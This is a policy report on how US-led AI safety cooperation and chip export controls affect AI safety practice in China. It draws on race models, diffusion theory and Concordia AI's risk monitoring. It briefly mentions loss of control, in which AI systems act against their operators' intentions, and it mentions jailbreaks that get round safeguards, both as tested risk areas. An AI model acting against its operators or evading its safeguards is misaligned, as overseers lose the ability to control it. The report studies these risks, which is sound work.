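# How AI safety cooperation among allied states affects safety practice in the countries left out

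## Which states cooperate on AI safety, and who is left out?

AI safety cooperation among allied states is joint work by the United States and its partners, begun in late 2023, to test advanced AI models and limit the serious harm those models could cause. They cooperate mainly through a ten-member network of government testing bodies, which does not include China, the second leading developer of advanced AI. The United States and some of its partners also apply export controls (rules that forbid certain sales abroad or require a licence for them) to the chips used to train AI, and China is the main target. People disagree about how the cooperation and the export controls affect safety practice in China, meaning the testing, safeguards, release decisions, incident reporting and research by which developers and regulators there try to prevent serious harm. Other countries are also left out,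 but nearly all the evidence concerns China, so general claims about "excluded states" are usually claims about China alone.

### Safety institutes and shared testing

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI models or develops methods for testing them. The British and American governments announced the first two in November 2023, TIME reported, because they wanted the technical capacity to judge the newest models themselves. Institutes do research, test models (before release, if the developer agrees) and write guidance for companies. According to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, the more established institutes had 20 to 30 staff and budgets of around $10 million a year, though the British institute had about £50 million. Only the European Union's AI Office also had a regulatory role. Elsewhere,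 testing depended on developers' consent. The director of the US institute said that all the leading developers of frontier models, the most capable models of the day, had committed to working with it on tests.

"Shared evaluation" means that two or more institutes run the same tests on the same model and compare their methods. This is difficult. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify its trained parameters. One of the tests was GSM8K, a public set of grade-school maths problems. All three teams showed the model eight worked examples and let it reason step by step before answering. Even so, the model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test and 96.4% in the American one, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing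 of Foundation Models*.

The teams then swapped code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They found problems with two settings, the limit on how long the model's reasoning could run and the way the software picked the final answer out of the text. After the debugging, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. On a reading-comprehension test, the American score (82.7) beat the British one (73.3) by an even wider margin because the Americans had put more work into their instructions and had asked the model to reason first, not because anyone had made a mistake.

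The institutes wanted to learn about procedure, not to measure danger, so they accepted benchmarks they knew were too easy. But the exercise suggests that members, unlike outsiders, get a colleague's code and logs and somebody to go through them with. A Chinese laboratory could download the same model, run the same public test and get 90%, but it could not work out from the British and American scores alone which of its settings was off.

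### The institute network and its powers

The network grew out of the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed at a summit in South Korea on 21 May 2024. The statement declares an ambition to build a network "among key partners" but does not define a key partner or explain how a country becomes one. By September, Kenya had a seat in the network. Germany and Italy had both signed the statement but had no seats of their own, though the EU's seat covers them indirectly.

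The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, with the United States as chair. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024), a notice from the American National Standards Institute, gives the opening agenda as synthetic content, the testing of foundation models and risk assessment for advanced systems.

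A year later, in San Diego, the members dropped "safety" from the network's name, renaming it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a "re-focus" on the science of evaluation.

The network's output since then fits its new name. In February 2026 the members published a list of points they agreed on, set out in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. These include that evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, report their methods so that others can repeat the work, and state their uncertainty. In July, back in Seoul, they issued their first full guidance document, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation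 and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). This manual for independent evaluators who use existing, software-marked tests explains how to choose a benchmark, draw out a model's full ability so that the test does not underrate it, and debug the result. It leaves out the tests that bear most directly on serious harm: attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of AI agents (systems that plan and carry out tasks with tools), and studies of how much a model helps a person to do something. It points readers to public guidance on some of these, and the members plan to address agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

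The network cannot impose requirements on its members or on AI developers. The Seoul signatories listed steps that their cooperation "may include", several of them only "where appropriate". CSIS found no provision for leadership or voting in the founding statement and inferred that the default was consensus, with members free to opt in. The statement does not require members to test models, publish results or share findings with each other. Developers' duties, where they exist, come from national or EU law.

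Members do use this freedom. The third joint exercise tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity risks. Britain, Singapore and Japan led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists nine participants, which do not include the United States. Being outside the group therefore denies China access but does not free it from any rule that binds the members.

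### Three kinds of exclusion

"Exclusion" can refer to membership, to technology or to information, and arguments about it often slide from one to another.

Non-member states do not attend the network's meetings, take part in its joint tests or help draft its guidance. Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* called China "notable by its absence" from the network, given that it had attended the first summit. The Seoul text contains no rule against China. CSIS suggested that the network should be open to new members but could ask them to prove that they had something to contribute. China would presumably pass such a test on technical capacity more easily than Kenya, a member that in late 2024 had not yet said whether it would set up an institute. (China had no counterpart body either until February 2025, when a group of its institutions launched the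 China AI Safety and Development Association, CnAISDA.) Political alignment seems to explain the membership better, and American officials have since used language that fits this explanation. NIST, the standards agency that houses the US institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), wrote in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that US participation aims, among other things, to "counter authoritarian influence". British statements about the network refer instead to global trust and adoption.

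Export controls, above all those on AI chips, restrict countries' access to technology. Companies that break them face legal penalties, so the controls constrain a country more than exclusion from a workshop does. The countries they target are also not the same as those left out of the network. Norway, for example, has no seat of its own in the network but is not a target of the chip controls.

Exclusion from information is harder to see. In February 2026 the members left open what evaluators should share and what they should withhold. Canada's institute then argued for as much openness as possible about a test's purpose and method, but for withholding test data on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats, along with details of tricks that defeat a model's safeguards. It reasoned that such material could help an attacker, and that a model trained on the test questions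 will score too well. Both reasons apply to publication anywhere, and neither is specific to China. But trusted partners can still share the material privately. Britain and Canada agreed in October 2026 to share information on frontier risks and to explore coordinated evaluations, according to the UK government's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

That agreement leaves out eight of the network's ten members as well as China. CSIS had already warned that the law might stop institutes from sharing sensitive information about models even with each other. Access to information therefore differs among the network's own members, as well as between members and outsiders. But much of what the network produces is freely available to non-members. The July 2026 manual is public and mentions the needs of businesses and governments "in the Network and outside of it", and a Chinese evaluator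 can use it as readily as an Australian one.

### Two declarations with different signatories

The wider political declarations have different members again. On 1 November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed the Bletchley Declaration, which the UK government (2023) described as a shared understanding of the opportunities and risks of frontier AI. They also agreed that governments need to work together on the most significant challenges. Six months later, the Seoul signatories, who did not include China, cited the Bletchley summit as the origin of their own plan.

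On 9 November 2026, President Macron hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Its signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop it. They also promised to share information on serious incidents. Neither the United States nor China signed (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*), though the US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussions.

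Sources give different numbers of signatories because the list grew. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and describes the text as open to new endorsements. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Four of the nine are members of the institute network in their own right, while Bahrain and Sierra Leone have no connection with it.

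The United States belongs to the network but did not sign the Paris Call, while China is outside both but signed the Bletchley Declaration. The Paris signatories agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations and to create a public repository for them. If they build it, China will be able to read those findings without having signed the Call. Whether the allies exclude China therefore depends on which form of cooperation is meant, and when.

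### The other excluded states

Russia, Iran and North Korea are outside all of these arrangements, including Bletchley, and sanctions limit the technology they can buy. Outsiders know little about their safety practice, and North Korea publishes very little about its AI work. None of the three has a developer near the frontier, so there are few models to test and few decisions about dangerous capabilities to observe. The sanctions predate AI safety cooperation and cover far more than AI, so a before-and-after comparison can't isolate the effect of being left out of that cooperation.

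Filling this gap with findings from China would be risky. China has leading AI companies, a large research community and its own AI regulations. It also has enough influence to start institutions such as the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai, whose founding agreement 29 countries signed in July 2026. A state with none of these might react to exclusion quite differently, or hardly at all.

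### What counts as safety, and what counts as an effect

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", which complicates comparisons between China and the allies. English speakers tend to use "safety" for protection from accidents and unintended harm, and "security" for protection from an adversary, although the distinction is vague. *Anquan* can describe a model that refuses to help make a biological weapon, a server that hackers cannot enter, or a chatbot that keeps to the official line on politics. A rule that requires an *anquan* assessment may refer to any of these.

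Counting every Chinese AI document with *anquan* in the title will therefore turn up a great deal of safety activity, some of which is censorship, while counting only the documents translated with "safety" will miss work on dangerous misuse that was translated as "security". A slower but sounder method is to look at what a developer has to test for and count it if the harm is serious. English usage has been shifting too. Britain's AI Safety Institute is now the AI Security Institute, a change that hardly shows in Chinese because *anquan* can be used in both names.

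It is hard to tell whether allied cooperation raises or lowers safety practice in China, because nobody can observe what Chinese developers and regulators would have done without it. If Chinese companies publish more safety tests in 2026 than they did in 2023, allied cooperation may have had nothing to do with the increase. The models became far more capable in those years, and Chinese regulators have domestic reasons to worry about them. A decrease would be just as hard to attribute to allied cooperation.

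"Otherwise" also has two possible meanings here. It can mean a world in which the allies never cooperated on AI safety, or one in which they cooperated and included China. Comparing the present with each of these worlds could give opposite answers. If Chinese evaluators learn something from the network's published manual but would have learned more in its workshops, then allied cooperation has raised safety practice in China, and exclusion has kept it lower than it would have been. The first comparison shows whether allied cooperation helps or harms safety in the countries outside, while the second is useful to a government deciding whether to let China in.

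## By what routes could allied cooperation change a rival's safety practice?

Allied cooperation could change how the two sides compete, and therefore how cautious an excluded state thinks it can be. It could also spread knowledge, rules and commercial incentives to that state, even if nobody invites it to join. Economists have modelled the competitive routes in some detail, and many of their models build on a short 2013 paper.

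### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner then switches on its AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

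A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team dislikes a rival's winning. A team doesn't care who wins when e is 0, and regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. The leader wants to take as many precautions as it can without losing. If it chooses safety level s, the laggard can overtake only by going below s − D, because at s − D the two scores are level. The laggard then compares two payoffs:

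- If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability s, so the laggard expects (1 − e)s.
- If it cuts its safety to just under s − D, it wins and expects almost s − D.

Overtaking is worthwhile when s − D is greater than (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > D/e. The leader can therefore choose a safety level as high as D/e, or 1 if D/e is more than 1, without making overtaking worthwhile. This matches the result in the 2013 paper.

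*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) generalises the model and works out how careful the laggard is, which the original paper does not do. If the higher score wins for certain and D/e is below 1, the laggard's safety level settles at (1 − e) × D/e, which equals the threshold s − D. The laggard therefore stays just behind the leader, which stops the leader from taking more precautions.

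Now let the allies be the leader and China the laggard, with invented numbers:

| Case | Lead (D) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (D/e) | Laggard's threshold (s − D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Export controls widen the lead | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Exclusion also raises enmity | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

A wider lead on its own makes both sides more careful. If enmity also rises enough, both become less careful than at the start, and the laggard's safety falls much further than the leader's. Enmity lowers the laggard's safety both by limiting the precautions the leader can take and by making the laggard less willing to accept defeat.

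By the same formulas, extra enmity would cancel the safety benefit of the wider lead for the laggard if e rose from 0.5 to about 0.57, and for the leader if it rose to about 0.67. Between those two values, the policy makes the allies' laboratories safer and the excluded state's less safe, so an ally that judged it by its own companies' behaviour would think it was working.

Nobody has measured D or e for the United States and China, so the model can suggest the direction of an effect but not its size. It also leaves out several things that could change the direction.

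In the original model, only the winner's precautions affect the risk of disaster, so a careless team that loses does no harm. In reality, a Chinese company could release a dangerous AI model without winning the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues extended the original model so that the loser's precautions also affect the risk. In their simulations, which assumed high enmity, the risk rose steadily as the loser's share of responsibility grew. Each side bore the full burden of its caution but got less of the benefit, so it had less reason to be careful.

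In the model, safety work also does nothing but slow development. Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes this, citing research on environmental rules which found that good regulation can prompt innovations that recover some or all of its cost. Some AI safety work probably does pay for itself, since tests for unreliable behaviour also catch faults that would annoy customers. A test of whether an AI model helps to make a biological weapon is harder to justify commercially, and a laggard under pressure would presumably drop it sooner.

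Finally, in the model, nothing one team learns about safety reaches the other, so it cannot represent a Chinese evaluator downloading and using the institute network's manual.

### When a wider lead backfires

In the 2013 model, a wider lead never makes the laggard more reckless unless enmity rises too. Later models are less reassuring.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that are learning about a risky technology, with one behind the other. Each can use it now or wait to understand it better. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard waits unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is close behind, it uses the technology early despite the risk, and the shared risk falls if it catches up.

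The effect of technology denial on safety would then depend on how far behind and how hostile it leaves the rival. Export controls that put a country hopelessly far behind might lead it to stop taking risks. Controls that anger a capable country and keep it slightly behind could create the most dangerous combination in the model. China looks more like a capable country that is slightly behind, but whether it is hostile enough to take those risks is a political judgement that can't be derived from a model.

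*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar danger in a model of two states. Each state either pauses or races towards superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human ability), and racing carries an assumed 15% risk of catastrophe. Under some conditions, the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. But if both states think losing control of the AI would be bad enough, both pause out of self-interest. Evidence that convinced China of the danger might therefore do more for safety there than any change in the allies' lead.

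Even in the most optimistic model, the firm that is behind races until it catches up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster is possible whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. If that risk is high enough, the firms can sustain a strategy called "pacing", in which the leader pauses at some point and the follower races until it draws level, after which both can hold back together.

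In this model, the follower's haste does no harm because only the leading firm's capability creates risk, but in practice a follower's AI could be dangerous too. And if export controls stopped the follower from ever catching up, the two sides would never reach the stage where they hold back together. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about firms, though they think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

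There is a little experimental evidence on how people behave when they fall behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants raced for at least five rounds. Each round, a player chose either Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Each Unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

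The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that players' attitudes to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. An exploratory analysis of 338 players then found that people chose Unsafe more often when their opponent had just done so, and less often when they were ahead. The first pattern was fairly strong, but the second was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) and not in another (p = 0.113). The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI disaster would affect everyone. The paper's title therefore overstates its evidence, which better supports the idea that people copy a rival's carelessness.

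If states also copy each other, the allies' caution might encourage caution in China. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) suggests that the effect would be limited. It models three AI laboratories passing through a dangerous period of rapid progress, which takes 18 months if they race and 69 months under a common rule. If only one laboratory adopts the slower pace, the others slow down only partway, and the overall risk falls by much less than under the common rule. An allied agreement that omits China is closer to one-sided restraint than to a common rule. However, Gan's players are companies, and their responses depend on how the model divides the prize.

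### The security dilemma

Two states can become enemies even if neither wants to harm the other. In a security dilemma, one state takes steps to protect itself, another feels less secure and responds in kind, and both end up worse off. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) applies this old idea from international relations to the United States and China. It argues that AI makes the problem worse because nobody can count AI capabilities as they count missiles or planes, so two governments can easily disagree about who is ahead.

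Allied safety cooperation could contribute to such a dilemma. Members may see their tests for cyberattack and weapons risks as a way to find dangers early, but a Chinese official could suspect rival governments of pooling what they know about weapons while they restrict China's supply of chips. Even if that suspicion were wrong, it could persuade China to put speed first.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches the best humans at every kind of thinking.) If neither side races, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each side does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both are better off if neither races than if both do.

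They reject this as a description of reality. They argue that it understates the dangers of racing and overstates what the winner would gain, and that when one side races, the other becomes more likely to race too. They also list slowing competitors as one of the priorities of a country that is racing. China could therefore take export controls as a sign that the United States is racing, even if American safety rules were strict.

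The two sides disagree mainly about what China would do if the allies left it alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race. If China would race anyway, excluding it does little harm to safety. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, in which case American pressure could cause the race that Americans fear.

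The security dilemma can also work through domestic politics. Abiri uses "Regulation Sacrifice" for the argument that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race, and finds officials and companies making that argument in both the United States and China. One sign of the dilemma would be Chinese officials citing foreign restrictions when they weaken or delay a safety rule. Such statements would not be conclusive, because companies that dislike a rule will use whatever argument is available. They would be stronger evidence if the same people had supported the rule before the restrictions.

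Feeling threatened could also make a country more careful in some respects. A government that expects foreign attacks has good reason to protect its models from theft and tampering. But it could do so while giving its developers less time to test for loss of control. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both concerns because it means both "security" and "safety".

### Safety knowledge and risk compensation

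Better safety methods might not make a rival safer, because of the safety-performance tradeoff. At any given level of knowledge, a developer can make its system more capable only by making it less safe, and vice versa. A safety breakthrough lets the developer have more of both, but it can choose to use the whole gain to increase capability. Economists call this risk compensation. Another example is cyclists who ride faster because they are wearing helmets.

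Suppose a developer can deploy a powerful system with a 20% risk of disaster or a weaker one with a 5% risk. It decides that 20% is too much and deploys the weaker system. Then a new safety method cuts the powerful system's risk to 12%, which the developer finds acceptable, so it deploys that system instead. The risk the world faces rises from 5% to 12%. A modest safety improvement can therefore increase the overall risk by making a developer willing to deploy a more dangerous system. A larger improvement that cut the powerful system's risk to 3% would have made everyone safer.

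Robert Trager, Nicholas Emery-Xu and three colleagues built a model of this tradeoff. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which introduces an interactive version, explains that competition can cancel the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough. But some developers already push performance as far as they practically can. They gain nothing by trading away extra safety, so for them a safety improvement always reduces risk. Oddly, this implies that safety methods do the most good when a reckless rival uses them, and may do little when the rival is already fairly careful.

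The model's builders differ on how worried to be. *Safety Not Guaranteed* presents a real possibility that safety improvements will increase overall risk when competitors are holding back from the riskiest technologies. Modeling Cooperation considers an outright increase very unlikely in practice, because it depends on restrictive assumptions. It seems more reasonable to expect a partial loss of the benefit, so that safety methods that reach China should still improve safety there, but by less than their technical quality would suggest.

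By contrast, sharing information about capabilities can be dangerous. When institutes publish test results, rivals learn how strong each other's models are. Armstrong and colleagues found that, at the highest level of enmity, disaster is more likely when every team knows the others' capabilities than when each knows only its own, because teams that discover they are nearly level cut corners to get ahead.

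Emery-Xu and colleagues showed that this depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how reliably a small advantage in performance leads to victory. In a very decisive race between hostile states, public information increases the risk. When luck matters more, public information is safer than private information, because countries that learn they are far behind stop taking chances. Fudenberg and Koh also favour openness, for a different reason. If a firm can hide its progress until it deploys a system, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes mutual restraint harder to sustain.

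The models therefore support no general conclusion about whether allied test results make an excluded state more careful. *Information in Risky Technology Races*, which presents the information model, warns against relying too heavily on any single model, including its own.

Allied states can also bargain with knowledge. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a deal in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard gives up one kind of technology in return. The deal needs no outside enforcer, because the laggard can start racing again if the leader stops sharing. When the rewards of winning are high, it works only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too large nor too small. A policy of exclusion rules out this kind of trade. The harm would be a missed improvement in China's safety practice rather than a decline in it.

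### How rules spread to outsiders

Race models treat each state as a single competitor. Research on diffusion, the spread of a rule or practice from one country to another, pays more attention to why governments adopt particular policies. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett's *The International Diffusion of Liberalism* (2006) distinguished four mechanisms by which free-market and democratic policies could spread. They amount to learning, imitation, competition and pressure, and none requires the adopting state to belong to an alliance or other group.

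**Learning** means adopting a practice because evidence from elsewhere suggests that it works. It should improve safety in the excluded state if the allies publish enough for outsiders to judge the results. Learners tend to be selective, so Chinese evaluators would take up the tests that had found real faults, adapt them to their own models and ignore the rest. Learning can also discourage safety work, because an outsider who sees years of allied testing find nothing alarming may conclude that testing is a waste of money.

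**Imitation** means copying a practice because respected countries have it. A government might set up a safety body to look like a responsible power, before anyone knows whether such bodies reduce harm. If imitation is the route, we would expect new institutions and documents that sound like the allies' own, but little change in which models companies release. Exclusion could encourage or discourage imitation, since some governments would copy the allies to show that they belong among them, while others would not want to resemble their adversaries.

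Imitation may also fade quickly. Shipan and Volden's *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (2008) examined how smoking restrictions spread among the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000. It found evidence of all four mechanisms, but the effect of imitation was the shortest-lived. American cities differ greatly from rival great powers, so this is at most a hint about what to look for.

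In this literature, **competition** mostly means competition for customers and investment. A government may relax its rules to keep its companies from falling behind foreign ones, but competition can also raise standards if buyers prefer tested products. Which effect to expect therefore depends on who the customers are. A bank choosing a model to handle its customers' accounts might well insist on evidence of safety, while a hobbyist who wants a free model probably would not.

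**Pressure** covers threats, sanctions and conditions on aid or trade. Its effect on safety depends on whether the target can get relief by improving its safety practice. A country that expects the same penalties whatever it does has no reason to improve its testing to avoid them, and it may resent them enough to make its testing worse.

### Market access

Foreign rules can change a company's behaviour even if its own government does nothing. In *The Brussels Effect* (2012), the legal scholar Anu Bradford argued that the European Union often sets rules for the world in this way. Companies want to sell in Europe, so they follow its rules there. If making separate versions of a product costs too much, they follow the same rules everywhere. Home governments may later adopt similar rules, because exporters that already meet them want their domestic competitors to do the same.

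Market access should raise safety practice among Chinese companies that sell to allied countries, but some safety measures are much easier than others to limit to one market. A company can turn on an output filter for European users and leave it off at home. If it removes dangerous material from a model's training data, however, it would have to train a second model to offer a version without that protection. Market access should therefore have more influence on measures built into the model than on filters, warnings and paperwork.

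Access to allied markets gives allied governments less influence over the safety of open-weight models, because users don't have to buy anything and can remove many of the safeguards. Bans can also remove this influence completely. If allied governments ban a Chinese company's products, the company has no sales in those markets to protect and no commercial reason to meet allied standards.

### Clubs that penalise outsiders

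The economist William Nordhaus proposed a more deliberate form of pressure in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Countries benefit when others cut their emissions, so each is tempted to leave the cuts to the others. He suggested that a group of countries agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a tariff on imports from every country that did not join. In his simulations, no coalition without penalties was both stable and ambitious, but with fairly small tariffs a large coalition could hold together and make deep cuts.

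The idea carries over to AI safety fairly naturally. Everyone gains when a developer holds back a dangerous model, but the developer bears the cost. A safety club could require members to test frontier models and could restrict trade with countries that did not. If the restrictions cost an outsider more than testing would, it would do better to test its models and join.

Any country can join Nordhaus's club by meeting its standard, and the penalty then stops. The allies' arrangements lack both features. The institute network has set no standard that would earn China a seat, and it does not oblige even its own members to test models. The chip controls penalise China, but Chinese developers cannot escape them by testing more carefully. Club theory therefore gives little reason to expect the current network and export controls to improve safety in China. It would instead support a policy in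 which the allies offered access in return for safety measures they could check.

Even that policy could fail, because a large country can retaliate or form its own club. Nordhaus's penalties work because access to the members' markets is worth more to most countries than the cost of joining. But a government that regards frontier AI as essential to its security might accept almost any tariff to avoid foreign inspection.

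### Telling the routes apart

The table gives each route's predicted effect on safety practice in an excluded state, and an observation that would count against the prediction.

| Route | Predicted effect | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Wider allied lead | Up, if hostility stays moderate or the laggard falls far behind | Developers test less or release sooner as the gap widens, though hostility has not grown |
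| Security dilemma | Down | Testing holds steady or grows after new restrictions, and nothing at home explains it |
| Shared safety methods | Up, but by less than their technical quality suggests | Developers adopt the methods, then release systems they had held back as too dangerous |
| Published capability results | Down between close, hostile rivals in a decisive race; often up otherwise | Close rivals become more careful after learning that they are level |
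| Learning | Up | Methods that found nothing spread as fast as methods that found real faults |
| Imitation | Up on paper, with little change in practice | New safety bodies delay or stop the release of models |
| Competition for customers | Up where buyers want evidence of safety, down where they want speed or low prices | Companies with very different customers change in the same way |
| Market access | Up among exporters, mainly for measures built into the model | Exporters are no more careful than companies that sell only at home |
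| Pressure, including clubs | Up if better safety brings relief; otherwise no change or down | Practice improves under penalties that offer no relief, or stays the same when relief is on offer |

Several of these routes can produce the same event. If a Chinese regulator issued testing guidance that resembled the institute network's manual, learning, imitation and market access could each explain it. Details would help to show which was responsible. If it was market access, exporters would probably change their practices first. A regulator that had learned from the manual would probably select and adapt parts of it, whereas one that was imitating it would copy the headings and terminology whether or not they suited Chinese models.

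The routes can also offset each other. Chinese developers might adopt allied testing methods and, in the same year, shorten their testing for fear of falling behind. The total amount of safety work could then stay the same even though cooperation had strong effects in both directions. A rise in the total would not rule out a security dilemma, because learning might have outweighed it. Evidence of which developers changed their practices, how and when is therefore more useful than a count of Chinese safety activity.

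## Has safety practice in China risen or fallen since 2023?

By most measures, safety practice in China has risen since 2023, but it started low and the gains are uneven. Chinese researchers publish several times as many papers on the dangers of advanced AI as they did in 2023, and some leading Chinese models have better safeguards than their predecessors. Developers rarely published safety results until the autumn of 2026, when several of the largest announced new tests or precautions within a few weeks. Loss of control has received much less attention, and the risk scores of frontier models worldwide have risen despite the better safeguards.

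Much of the evidence comes from one organisation, Concordia AI, which researches AI safety in China and advises companies on it. Concordia counts the papers, runs a public monitor of model risks and carried out an outside assessment that DeepSeek paid for. A flaw in its approach could therefore distort several measures at once.

### Safety research

China's output of research papers on frontier AI safety has risen since 2023, according to Concordia's count, which goes back further than the other measures. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), which Concordia published that May, found an average of nearly 15 papers a month over the previous six months, up from 6 a month over the seven months before. Concordia's 2026 edition put the figure at around 36 for June 2025 and 57 for April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear*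 (2026). The April 2026 figure is more than nine times the monthly average for mid-2023.

The 2024 count included papers and preprints that had a substantial contribution from Chinese authors and studied frontier AI, which mostly meant large models or AI for scientific research. Concordia excluded safety work on smaller models. It also excluded work on AI security, such as protecting a model's parameters from theft, which removes much of what *anquan* covers besides safety. Some overlap with official values remains. For example, FLAMES, a benchmark the report highlighted, tests whether models are harmless and whether they respect Chinese values such as harmony.

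The growth is probably real but smaller than it looks. The later figures are for single months, which a conference deadline can push up or down. An academic studying jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) in 2023 might have had to use a small model, and the paper would not have counted. The same academic would probably use a large model now, because many capable open-weight ones are available to download, and the paper would count. Some of the work also happened outside China. US-based researchers did the safety research that put ByteDance on Concordia's 2024 list.

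In 2024 the most common subject was alignment, which Concordia defined as controlling what AI systems tend to do and making their actions benefit society. Few papers tried to explain what happens inside frontier models. Researchers who wrote tests had begun to check for power-seeking and help with chemical or biological misuse, in addition to toxic language, bias and forbidden content.

Universities do most of this research. Concordia's 2024 list had 11 key groups, each with at least one senior author on three or more of the papers. The 2026 list has 28, including 20 at universities. Shanghai AI Laboratory, which both develops models and studies their safety, co-wrote about one paper in ten. Independent safety researchers have "basically no money", according to an essay by Nick Corvino in the newsletter ChinaTalk, cited by EconoTimes. University papers don't oblige companies to test their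 models, so the number of papers is better evidence of how much expertise China has than of how its developers use it.

### Better safeguards and higher risk

Concordia also tests the models themselves. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform covers 15 developers worldwide, including American and Chinese ones, and four risk areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Some tests measure capability, such as whether a model can exploit a software flaw, and others measure safety, such as how often it refuses harmful requests or resists jailbreaks. The platform gives each model a Risk Index in each area.

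*10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* reports the platform's first results, for the third quarter of 2025. Over the previous year, the highest Risk Index reached by any model rose by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. Because this measure is a record high, it cannot fall, and one careless developer can raise it while all the others improve.

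The results for individual model families are more useful because developers within each country moved in different directions. In China, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen showed early spikes in cyber, biological and chemical risk that later fell, while Tencent's Hunyuan rose steeply in biological risk. Among the American families, GPT and Claude stayed low throughout, while xAI's Grok rose sharply in loss-of-control risk.

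Many safeguards were weak. On one set of harmful biology questions, only 15% of models refused more than 80% of the time, and 35% refused less than 20% of the time. On a test that used 31 kinds of jailbreak, 40% of models scored above 80, but only the GPT and Claude families did so consistently.

In May 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that safeguards against misuse had improved in the first quarter but that there had been no progress on loss of control. One likely reason is that misuse is easier to train against. A developer can write thousands of requests for help with malware or nerve agents and teach the model to refuse them. It's much harder to write such a list for loss of control, and the platform relies partly on indirect signs such as honesty to assess it. In the platform's first report, 30% of models scored below 50 on an honesty test.

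In August, Concordia AI announced that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. It had launched a new version of the platform on 19 July, so changes in the tests or the scoring may explain part of the increase.

Risk can rise while safeguards improve because it also depends on what a model can do for somebody who gets past them. Suppose that attackers ask two models for help with the same 100 dangerous tasks (the numbers are invented):

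| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks the model is capable of | 20 | 80 |
| Share of those that its safeguards stop | 50% | 75% |
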